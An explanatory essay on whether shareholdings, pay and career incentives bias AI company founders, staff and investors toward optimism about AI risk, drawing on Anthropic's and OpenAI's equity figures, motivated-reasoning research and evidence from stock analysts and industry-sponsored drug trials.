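# Financial and career incentives toward optimism among AI builders and investors

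## What the charge says and what would have to be true

People who build artificial intelligence, invest in it or govern economies that depend on it gain if it turns out to be safe and profitable. Critics argue that this interest makes them more optimistic about AI's risks than the evidence warrants. The idea is much older than AI, and its best-known wording comes from Upton Sinclair, the American novelist who ran for governor of California in 1934. It is "difficult to get a man to understand something," Sinclair used to tell his audiences, "when his salary depends upon his not understanding it." Quote Investigator's *Long history of a famous quotation* traces the line to 11 December 1934, when the Oakland Tribune printed an instalment of Sinclair's forthcoming book about the lost campaign, *I, Candidate for Governor, and How I Got Licked*. The quotation site WIST (2020) places it in chapter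 20 of the book, published in 1935. Some writers credit H. L. Mencken instead, but Quote Investigator found no support for that. It did find forerunners, including the politician William Jennings Bryan, who wrote in 1893 that it is useless to argue with a man whose opinion rests on a pecuniary interest, and that one can only outvote him. Sinclair makes the more specific claim that the man actually fails to understand, rather than pretending not to.

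The charge is that AI builders and investors find reassuring arguments more convincing than they should, and alarming ones less so, because they hold shares, jobs and reputations that would lose value if AI proved too dangerous to sell. If so, their interests partly explain why they tell the public that the risks are manageable, and the public should give their word less weight than the same word from someone with nothing to lose. A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, argues that AI companies pay nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to release, so anyone whose job is to sound the alarm may lose a great deal of money by doing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, put less weight on money. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online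 supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant the cynical story "a grain of truth" but think ordinary self-delusion, overconfidence and a culture used to extreme risk explain more.

### Motivated reasoning, conflict of interest, lying and error

Motivated reasoning means forming or keeping a belief partly because one wants it to be true, usually without noticing. The standard account is the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). It holds that people who want to reach a conclusion search their memory for facts and rules that would support it, and try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. For example, students who want to believe they will do well may recall more of their past successes than of their failures. They feel objective because they don't see that a different wish would have brought different memories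 to mind.

Kunda also argues that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, and that they often accept conclusions they dislike when the contrary arguments are strong. If she is right, wishes should influence belief most where evidence is thin and there are respectable arguments on both sides. Forecasts about machines that nobody has built yet fit that description fairly well.

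A conflict of interest, by contrast, is a situation in which a person's own interest could distort a judgment that others rely on. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, defines it as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary one, such as patients' welfare or the integrity of research. The conflict exists whether or not the interest influences anyone, so saying that a doctor has one describes the doctor's situation without judging the doctor's character. Secondary interests include professional advancement and recognition as well as money, but policies focus on money mainly because it is easier to measure and regulate.

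Professionals told they have a conflict of interest often reply that people should judge their decisions, not their finances. The National Academies' answer is that outsiders can seldom establish motives, and that most people affected by a decision cannot check it, or can check it only after the damage is done. This answer applies to AI with little change.

Conflicts in this sense are common in AI research. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. It found that 27.65% of them, and more than a third of those from 2024, had at least one author with a company affiliation, which the study's strict definition always counts as a conflict. The study did not test whether these papers reached more optimistic conclusions than the rest, so the figure measures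 how often the risk of bias arises, not how often bias results.

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition, on which a person lies by making a statement they believe to be false to someone else, intending that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. An executive who believes the chance of disaster is 30% but says it is 1% is lying, even if 1% happens to be correct. If the executive sincerely believes the 1% figure, stating it is not a lie, however wrong it turns out to be. The entry also describes paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. A company palters if it answers questions about its next model with accurate but irrelevant facts about the last one, hoping that listeners will draw the wrong conclusion.

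That leaves honest error, a mistaken belief not caused by the person's wishes. It is the hardest of these to tell from motivated reasoning, and psychologists argued about the difference for years. Kunda recounts how critics in the 1970s reinterpreted the existing experiments, suggesting that people might draw self-serving conclusions only because those conclusions fitted what they already believed. An engineer who has seen many predicted disasters fail to happen may expect the same of the next one, and might do so whatever their salary.

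Yoshua Bengio's *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* is a first-hand account in which both evidence and wishful thinking seem to be present. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and followed its argument that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He went on feeling good about his own research, "somehow looking the other way." He writes that it is painful to think one's work may have contributed to something destructive, and that human nature inclines people to take comfort in reassuring arguments. But he also had reasons to be calm, since human-level AI looked decades to centuries away and the systems in his laboratory were weak. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, he revised his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. Even he probably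 could not say how much of his earlier calm came from the evidence and how much from wishful thinking. The stake he describes is a career and an identity rather than shares in a company. He also warns that self-serving bias can affect people on both sides of the debate, himself included.

### Four beliefs that people call optimism

Optimism here means believing that AI's risks are lower, or more manageable, than the available evidence supports or than disinterested judges think. In practice people use the word for at least four beliefs:

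- Catastrophe is unlikely.
- Researchers can solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, in time.
- My company's taking part makes the outcome better.
- AI will pay off commercially.

A person can hold any one of these and reject another. Yudkowsky and Soares quote a prediction Sam Altman made before co-founding OpenAI, that AI would probably destroy the world and that "there will be great companies" before it did. If he meant it, he was confident about the business while expecting catastrophe.

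The plainest case is the belief that catastrophe is unlikely. In 2016, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was asked whether fear of an AI takeover was "valid" or "hysterical" and answered "more hysterical", according to Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

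Others at the companies trying to build superintelligence don't sound confident that alignment is on course. Evan Hubinger leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and says that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. When Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that, without more robust alignment, he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently.

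The belief that one's own company improves the odds often bridges that gap. As Fortune (2026) summarises the reasoning, no rival will act as responsibly, so one's own company has the best chance of building very powerful AI safely. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, thinks the head of each leading company sincerely believes that the world would do best if his own company won, and that "obvious selfish motives also happen to align" with that belief. Of the four, this one may be the most convenient for a builder, because it turns a fear of AI into a reason to go on building it. A builder can also keep believing it after bad news about the technology, unlike the belief that catastrophe is unlikely.

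Commercial optimism differs from the other kinds because it concerns profit rather than danger. It is also the belief that an investor's returns depend on most directly, so a shareholder who expects ten good years and then disaster still has reason to buy.

Whether someone counts as an optimist, even on a single question, depends on the standard of comparison. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at between 10% and 25%, and concluded that there is a 75% to 90% chance that everything goes fine. He is an alarmist compared with Zuckerberg, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that executives like him are, if anything, guessing too low. They point out that engineers aim to keep a bridge's chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Judging whether Amodei is optimistic therefore requires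 an independent view of what the probability should be.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the charge has four premises and a fifth that draws the practical conclusion:

1. Builders and investors have large stakes in how AI turns out.
2. Stakes like these change what people believe, and not just what they assert.
3. The stakes did the changing here; the companies did not merely hire people who were optimists already.
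4. The change favours optimism on the question being asked.
5. So listeners should discount what builders and investors say about that question.

Few people dispute that the stakes are large, and some of the fortunes are worth billions of dollars. The sections on money, on careers and research funding, and on governments test this premise. The last two matter because people can have a stake without owning shares, as Bengio's case shows.

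It is much harder to establish whether stakes change what people believe, because a person with a reason to believe something usually has the same reason to say it. The history of the tobacco companies is a test case for claims made without belief, and insiders who trusted their own dangerous products are a test case for claims made sincerely. Experiments can separate the two by paying people for correct judgments, and psychology offers some explanations of why people come to believe what benefits them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that what people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they really anticipate can all differ, and they suspect that some executives who quote frightening odds don't feel them. If Cowen is right that the chief executives mean what they say, they are not lying, but their beliefs could still be the result of motivated reasoning.

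The premise about hiring addresses a rival explanation. A company could be full of optimists because pay made them optimistic or because worried people never applied. Yudkowsky and Soares say that some people in 2015 did think aligning a superintelligence might be really difficult, and that "None of them founded OpenAI." Dates can help separate the two explanations. Alexander points to an October 2013 record of Amodei discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei was working outside the technology industry, so Anthropic's shares cannot have produced that worry. Anyone who thinks pay produced a particular optimist's calm should be willing to check the dates too. The section on whether optimists join AI companies or AI companies make optimists covers the wider evidence.

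Many commentators make the opposite charge, that AI companies exaggerate the danger to advertise how powerful their products are, to distract from present harms or to win regulation that shuts out competitors. Alexander rejects all three versions. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. He says people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people outside them. This counts against the theory that the warnings are marketing. But company staff could still be biased toward optimism, because his statement would also be true if they were less likely than outsiders to raise the alarm.

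One could accuse staff at organisations that warn about AI of pessimism on the same grounds, since they would lose their jobs if the risk turned out to be negligible. Because incentives could explain either view, the charge needs other evidence to support it. For builders, the direction of the incentive probably also differs between the four beliefs. Money pushes fairly clearly towards believing that AI will be profitable and that one's own company should be in the race, and less clearly towards believing that catastrophe is unlikely. The section on AI builders who warn of catastrophe and keep building tests this premise.

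Listeners can have reason to discount optimism about AI even if some of the premises are false. If pay changes only what people say, listeners still have good reason to discount the statements, and would gain a lot by learning what the speakers think in private. If companies hire optimists instead of making them, a staff's shared confidence is still a poor sample of informed opinion, but taking away their shares would do little to change it. This particular case for discounting an optimist fails if the optimist has no large financial or career stake, or has one that favors pessimism. The section on discounting covers how large the adjustment should be, and the section on remedies covers ways to remove or reverse those stakes for the people whose judgment matters most.

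People who make claims about AI seem to expect listeners to discount what they say if they stand to profit from it. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives, some readers took his warning for publicity. He replied, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that he had left before any of his equity vested, or became his own, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He had been there four months, and vesting began at six. His lack of equity removes one reason for disbelieving him, though it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

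A biased belief can still be true. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* observes that AI company staff often think their employer's survival lets them reduce the risk of catastrophe, for instance by paying for cheap safety measures that a competitor would skip. This belief is very convenient for them, and the contributor adds that it is unclear how wrong it is. Giving the employees' opinion no weight still leaves open whether their company helps, and the answer has to come from what the company does.

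## How much money AI founders, employees and investors have at stake

The size of the stakes is the easiest part of the charge to check. It became easier on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, because a public company must disclose its leaders' shareholdings and pay. OpenAI is still private, so most of what outsiders know about its owners comes from court testimony and the press.

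### How AI companies pay their staff

Frontier AI companies pay employees a salary and, usually, a larger amount in equity. Some of the equity comes as stock options. An option lets an employee buy a share later at a fixed exercise price, so an option to buy at $3 is worth about $97 when the share trades at $100. The rest comes mostly as restricted stock units, or RSUs, which are promises to give the employee shares once certain conditions are met.

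Employees usually have to stay in the job to receive their shares. Suppose an engineer is granted 48,000 RSUs that vest in equal monthly parts over four years. If she resigns or is dismissed after eighteen months, she keeps 18,000 and loses the other 30,000. At $100 a share, she loses $3 million on top of her salary. Private companies often add a second condition, such as a stock-market listing. Anthropic's board has promised new RSUs to Dario Amodei, the CEO, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Some depend on their staying and some on the company's listing, according to *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026).

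Vested shares can be hard to sell too. A private company's shares have no public market, so staff often wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy from them. When a company does list, insiders normally sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that insiders and other early holders can sell about 303 million more shares on 15 December, another 303 million on 5 January, and 353 million each on 19 January and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion can be sold after the company reports its results for 2026, and the rest over the next year.

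Because of these restrictions, an employee who starts to worry about her company can't sell her unvested or locked-up shares as an ordinary shareholder could. Her salary comes from the same company, so her savings and income both depend on it, and about all she can do to protect her savings is help keep the share price up. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* points out that shares in Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had held on.

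### What Anthropic's founders and staff own

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold almost equal stakes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, cites the company's filing, which shows stakes ranging from 231.8 million shares for Sam McCandlish to 244.2 million for Tom Brown, with Dario Amodei at 240.6 million. Together they had about 1.69 billion shares at the end of September, roughly 10% of the company. Each stake was worth about $14 billion at the $58.90 a share investors had paid in the spring, and about $30 billion by early December.

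Anthropic's co-founders have sold very little of their stake. Existing holders sold 23.6 million shares in the offering at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026) puts the co-founders' proceeds at nearly $2 billion, which would be almost all of those sales but only about 1.4% of what the co-founders owned. They have also pledged 80% of their shares to charity, so the value of their holdings overstates what they expect to keep.

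Their yearly pay is tiny by comparison. Stanciuc reports that Dario Amodei earned $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and options, and that his salary doubled to $1.4 million in July 2026. An eight-cent rise in the share price adds more to his wealth than all his 2025 pay did.

Reports of Anthropic's value differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, partly because the price has moved a lot and partly because reporters count different shares. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) gave a value of $1.5 trillion. At $83 each, that is about 18 billion shares, which must include shares not yet issued, such as those behind options, RSUs and convertible notes (loans that turn into shares). Only about 13.4 billion shares were outstanding after the offering, worth $1.1 trillion at that price.

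*The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the company's value briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day and ended the day at $1.27 trillion. The closing price was only 13% below the opening price, so much of the apparent crash probably comes from the same confusion, with the larger share count used for the first figure and the smaller one for the second.

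| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of the 13.4 billion shares outstanding | Value of about 18.3 billion shares, including those not yet issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November (offer price) | $83.00 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November (close) | $97.17 | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| 20 November (close) | $88.30 | $1.2 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| 3 December (close) | $121.04 | $1.6 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
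| 4 December (close) | about $126 | $1.7 trillion | $2.3 trillion |

The price on 3 December comes from MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026), which also reports that the shares had closed below $83 as late as 25 November. The last row applies the 4.1% rise reported in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink* to the 3 December price.

Anthropic employees' equity is usually valued at $232 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) gets this figure by adding the options on 1.774 billion shares and the RSUs for 1.027 billion more listed in the final prospectus, then multiplying the total by $83 a share. That is an average of $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees.

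The estimate could be too high or too low. It ignores the options' exercise price, which averages $2.91 and would reduce the total by only about $5 billion. It counts unvested awards that people will lose if they leave, and it omits shares that staff already own outright. It also dates from the day of pricing. At $126 a share, the same options and RSUs are worth about $353 billion.

*There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) gives a much larger number in its headline, reporting that staff gained $430 billion overnight. At the first day's closing price, the co-founders' shares and the staff's options and RSUs were together worth almost exactly that. If Fortune calculated the figure this way, it is the total value of those holdings, and most of that value existed before the listing.

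### OpenAI's stakes

OpenAI's staff have had to rely on tender offers to sell their shares. In October 2025 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. CNBC reported that OpenAI had authorised sales of more than $10 billion, so some people who could have sold evidently kept their shares, perhaps because they expected the price to rise, though tax could also explain it. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's average stock pay in 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee. That figure covers one year, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's $43.9 million, which is the value of awards built up over several years. OpenAI's employees may wait some time for a public market, since Sam Altman said in September 2026 that the company had delayed its plans to list.

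Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion. The case also made public his private journal from 2017, when the founders were arguing over whether to turn the non-profit into a business. In it, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. The entry is rare private evidence that a founder was thinking about his own wealth, though it doesn't record him deciding that AI was safer because of it.

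Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI. If only shares in one's own company counted, he would be one of the least exposed people in the industry. But he has invested widely in other companies, some of which gain when OpenAI spends money or when AI in general does well. The Wall Street Journal estimated in 2024 that his holdings were worth at least $2.8 billion, including a stake in Reddit, which licenses its data to OpenAI. His standing also depends on OpenAI's success.

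### What a 10% fall costs

Suppose Anthropic's leaders delay a release because they aren't satisfied that the model is safe, and the share price falls 10%, from $126 to $113.40. A co-founder who still has about 237 million shares loses about $3 billion on paper. For Dario Amodei, that is more than 160 times his pay for 2025.

A 10% fall in the share price would cost the average employee, who has options and RSUs on about 528,000 shares, $6.7 million. Cameron cites estimates by Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million after the listing and that 600 early ones held more than $100 million. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026), published the day before, put the richer group at 400 or more. If about 2,800 of 5,300 people are above $10 million, the median employee has only a little more than that, less than a quarter of the average. The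 600 richest would have at least $60 billion between them, and the 2,500 or so people below $10 million would have at most $25 billion. A 10% fall would cost the median employee $1 million to $1.5 million, depending on which day's price Hill.com used, and someone who joined last month with $2 million in RSUs would lose $200,000.

RSUs lose the same percentage of their value as the shares do, but options lose a larger percentage, especially for people who joined late. If the share price falls 10%, from $126 to $113.40, an option with an exercise price of $60 goes from being worth $66 to $53.40, a loss of 19%. Early employees whose options have an exercise price of $3 or less lose just over 10%.

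These losses occur only if the delay happens, and most employees can't decide whether it does. If the middle employee were a safety evaluator whose objection would raise the chance of a delay by five percentage points, the expected cost to her of objecting would be about $50,000 to $75,000, rather than the full $1 million or more. A founder who can order the delay faces the whole $3 billion loss. The founders do have that kind of power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company they own has 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, though a trust without a financial stake elects most of the board. Motivated reasoning may not depend on how much influence a person has. The evaluator would be richer if the model turned out to be safe, however little she can affect the decision, so she has the same reason as anyone else to want to believe it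 is.

The example assumes that investors dislike delays. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if safety decisions hurt profits, "the stock price will react" and investors will have reason to press the company. The only direct test so far doesn't fit that assumption very well. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and the shares rose 15.86% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The shares were already rising fast, so the announcement may have had no effect or may even have held them back. Still, one cannot assume that caution always costs shareholders money. A reckless release that ends in a public disaster could cost them far more than 10%, which gives staff a financial reason to prevent at least the accidents that the market would notice.

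The size of a possible loss also doesn't measure how strongly it influences someone. A founder with $30 billion who loses $3 billion will live exactly as before. An engineer who has just bought a house counting on her unvested RSUs might feel a $200,000 loss much more. Wealth can also make it easier to resign or say something the company dislikes, so someone who has already sold $1 million of shares can do either more easily than a colleague who needs next month's salary.

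### Investors

The listing also enriched outside investors, including Amazon and Google (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*). Both had been recording profits on Anthropic long before its shares could be traded. When a private company raises money at a higher price, accounting rules can require its existing investors to revalue their holdings and count the increase as income, even though they have sold nothing. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon reported pre-tax gains of $9.5 billion from Anthropic and total net income of $21.2 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also reported large gains on its private holdings, which include Anthropic. A lower price would reduce reported income, so executives at both companies have some reason to hope that Anthropic's prospects look good at the end of each quarter.

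Several of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. Alongside the public offering, the company sold $26 billion of shares to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. All of them sell chips, memory or computing power to the AI industry. If demand for AI weakened, they would lose sales, and their shares in Anthropic would probably lose value too.

A venture fund can be more exposed than a company of that size, because one successful investment may supply most of its return. Fortune reported in November that Sound Ventures, which the actor Ashton Kutcher co-founded, had turned $435 million into an Anthropic stake worth $7 billion. Venture managers commonly keep about a fifth of the profits. If Sound's do the same, they would share about $1.3 billion, and they would lose more than $100 million of that if the stake fell in value by a tenth.

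Diversified investors have much less at stake. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, and funds that track the index will have to buy its shares. If a saver has $200,000 in such a fund, with 3% of it in Anthropic, a 10% fall in Anthropic's shares would lose her $600, or 0.3% of her savings. Millions of people will soon have a stake roughly like this, and it seems too small to affect what they think about AI.

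Spreading money only across AI companies protects an investor less than it seems to. Kiplinger reports that on 4 December, news that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing sent Oracle down 9.5% and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, down 12.2%. Anthropic rose, so owning several companies did help that day, but it would help much less if investors came to doubt AI as a whole or if governments stopped the largest training runs. People who own a bit of everything also own the banks, airlines and hospitals that a dangerous AI system might damage. Their financial interest is closer to the public's than a venture fund's is, because the fund can lose no more than its stake however much harm the company does to others.

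### Whether the money has changed anyone's mind

These sums measure what people could gain or lose, but they don't show that the money has changed anyone's beliefs. Tallarita thinks stakes this large could influence how Anthropic's staff approach safety, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told NPR that so many new multimillionaires will "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". Both predictions are reasonable, but neither Tallarita nor Kreps has measured a change.

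The companies' public statements don't show whether money has biased their leaders either. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies develop it irresponsibly. The people with the most to gain from the listing approved that sentence, but it is weak evidence that money hadn't made them complacent, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding one. Amodei's promise on the day of the listing that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure is just as hard to interpret, because a biased chief executive who felt unbiased would make the same promise as an unbiased one.

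Tracking the same people over time would give better evidence. If a company asked its staff each year for the probability of a catastrophe, and kept the answers private, a researcher could check whether estimates fell as holdings grew. Comparing people who do the same job but joined a year apart would be better still, since at Anthropic that gap can mean a difference of tens of millions of dollars. The comparison would have to account for the fact that early recruits may have held different views when they joined.

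## How careers and research funding reward optimism

People who own no shares in AI companies can still lose a great deal from bad news about AI. An engineer who has spent ten years in capabilities work (making AI systems more powerful rather than safer) has career reasons to hope the technology is safe, even if she has sold all her equity or works at a university and never had any.

Promotion is the most obvious career incentive toward optimism. Managers promote people for results they can see, such as a model that ships on time and sells. If an engineer argues for a delay that prevents an accident, her managers see that the model is late but not that an accident was avoided.

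Her skills would also lose much of their market value if governments stopped the biggest training runs, and she can't reduce that risk as an investor could by selling some shares. Some of her expertise would transfer to safety research, though, so this interest pushes her more towards thinking that people like her should keep working on AI than towards thinking it is harmless.

An AI researcher's status depends on what her colleagues admire. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites an analysis by Birhane and colleagues of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, which appealed to technical performance far more often than to users' rights or ethical principles. But workplaces differ. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so an engineer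 there would hardly have lost friends by worrying about extinction, though she might have by concluding that Anthropic shouldn't exist. Social pressure there probably encouraged employees to believe that their company makes the outcome better, more than it encouraged them to believe that catastrophe is unlikely.

Finally, people have a reason to stay optimistic because judging their own past work harmful is uncomfortable, as Bengio found. This incentive probably grows with every year on the job, and retirement doesn't remove it. Similar discomfort can also encourage pessimism, since someone who gave up a well-paid job in protest has a reason to keep believing the protest was necessary.

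Nobody seems to have measured how much these interests affect what AI researchers think. Researchers have measured similar effects on Wall Street and in medicine, where the records are much better.

### Stock analysts

Brokerage houses employ analysts to forecast companies' earnings. They also earn commissions when clients trade and fees when they bring a company's shares to market, and both businesses do better when the forecasts are optimistic. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) tested whether the job market rewarded analysts for optimism, using the forecasts and employment histories of 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They had no pay data, so they looked at moves into and out of the ten most prestigious houses, where pay was much higher.

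For each stock, they checked whether an analyst's forecast was above the average of the other analysts' forecasts. An analyst's optimism score was the share of stocks on which their forecast was above that average, averaged over three years. Someone who was above it on 13 of 20 stocks would score 65%, just enough to be in the most optimistic tenth. To measure accuracy, they ranked the analysts covering each stock by the size of their errors, so that nobody lost points for following an unpredictable company. They then compared analysts of similar accuracy and experience, allowing for employer and the number of companies followed.

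In a typical year, about 27 of every 1,000 analysts at lesser firms moved up to a top one. The most optimistic tenth were 90% more likely to move up, at about 52 in 1,000. Optimists already at a top firm were 38% less likely to drop to a lesser one. The most pessimistic tenth did slightly worse than average, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Accuracy also helped analysts' careers. The least accurate tenth of analysts were 62% more likely than others to move down and 52% less likely to move up. But accuracy mattered less during the stock boom of the late 1990s, and also for analysts covering companies whose shares their own firm had underwritten. Optimism seemed to matter more for that second group, although the estimate is imprecise.

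These rewards favoured biased forecasts. The average forecast already tended to be higher than companies' later earnings, so analysts who forecast above it tended to be less accurate. The data cover what analysts published and where they worked, so they don't show whether the analysts believed their forecasts. Hong and Kubik describe Jonathan Cohen, an analyst at Merrill Lynch who valued technology companies with financial models and wouldn't use their managers' numbers. He left, and Merrill hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to use them. Blodget might have been cynical, he might have talked himself into believing the numbers, or he might have been a sincere enthusiast whom Merrill hired for that reason, and the job-move figures would look the same in each case.

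The study also doesn't show that analysts raised their forecasts in response to the rewards. Hong and Kubik point out that it takes some ability to write an optimistic report that clients find credible, so analysts may have been rewarded partly for that ability.

Brokerage houses rewarded optimism even though companies announce their earnings within a year, which soon exposes an analyst who is badly wrong. The comparison with AI is worrying because a forecast about superintelligence in 2035 can't be checked until then, so nobody can lose a promotion this year for getting it wrong.

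Careers can reward agreement as well as optimism. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for forecasts that departed from the consensus, even after allowing for accuracy. If careers in AI work the same way, new recruits have the most reason to adopt their colleagues' opinions. That would mean optimism in some laboratories and pessimism in an organisation that campaigns against superintelligence.

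### Doctors and drug trials

In 1995 researchers told a meeting of the American Heart Association that patients taking calcium-channel blockers, a fairly new and expensive treatment for high blood pressure, had more heart attacks than patients taking older, cheaper drugs. Doctors argued about the finding in the journals for months. For *Conflict of Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists*, Stelfox and colleagues (1998) sorted the articles into supportive, neutral and critical, and asked their authors about their finances. Of the supportive authors, 96% had financial ties to a company that made the drugs, compared with 60% of the neutral ones and 37% of the critics.

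The doctors are a closer parallel to the AI case than the analysts, because they were giving expert opinions about whether a product was dangerous. The association is very strong, but it doesn't show whether the money or the opinions came first. Companies look for speakers and consultants who already like their drugs, so the opinions could have attracted the money. Stelfox and colleagues also found that every supportive author had ties to some drug company, whatever it made, compared with 43% of the critics. That suggests something broader than payment for praising one product. Perhaps the supportive authors were generally comfortable with the industry, which might have been true before they received money or only afterward. Like the Wall Street data, the articles show only what people were willing to publish.

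There is much more evidence on clinical trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

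The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the standard checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment), so poor methods don't explain the gap. A company can get favourable results from a well-run trial by testing against a weak rival treatment, or by funding only trials it expects to win, without anyone involved having to believe anything false.

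The most suggestive finding about belief is that sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate in other studies. A trial's data limit what results its authors can report, but they have more freedom in interpreting those results, so one would expect wishes to have the most influence there. The authors may have been deceiving themselves or trying to please the sponsor. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

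There is good evidence that sponsorship goes with optimism about benefits, but this review provides hardly any on whether it goes with optimism about harms, which matter most for AI. Only four papers compared how sponsored and independent studies reported harms, and the estimate is so uncertain that sponsored studies could have been anywhere from 36% less likely to nearly three times as likely to report favourable results.

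### Company money in AI research

AI research has no evidence comparable to these 8,000 trials, but it does have the financial ties. Bosten and Kleinberg, cited above, found that the share of language-processing papers with a company-affiliated author stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018 and peaked at 36% in 2022. Only about a tenth of these papers had only company authors. The rest were mostly collaborations with universities, so academics who have never worked for a company often publish with people who do. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences, didn't require authors to declare conflicts of interest, and Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a checkbox for this.

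A researcher's listed affiliation doesn't show grants, fellowships or past jobs. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) looked for these on the websites of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Many professors didn't post enough information to tell, and the percentages change a lot depending on whether they are counted.

| Professors | Had direct funding from a large technology company | Had any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
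|---|---|---|
| All 267 | 77 of 149 known cases (52%) | 125 of 148 known cases (84%) |
| 135 working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| 49 who had published on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The last figure, which is the best known, leaves out 16 professors whose ties are unknown. With them included, at least 65% had a tie, and even an internship twenty years ago counted. Direct funding was no more common among the ethics researchers than among AI professors generally, so these numbers are no evidence that companies were singling out people who might criticise them.

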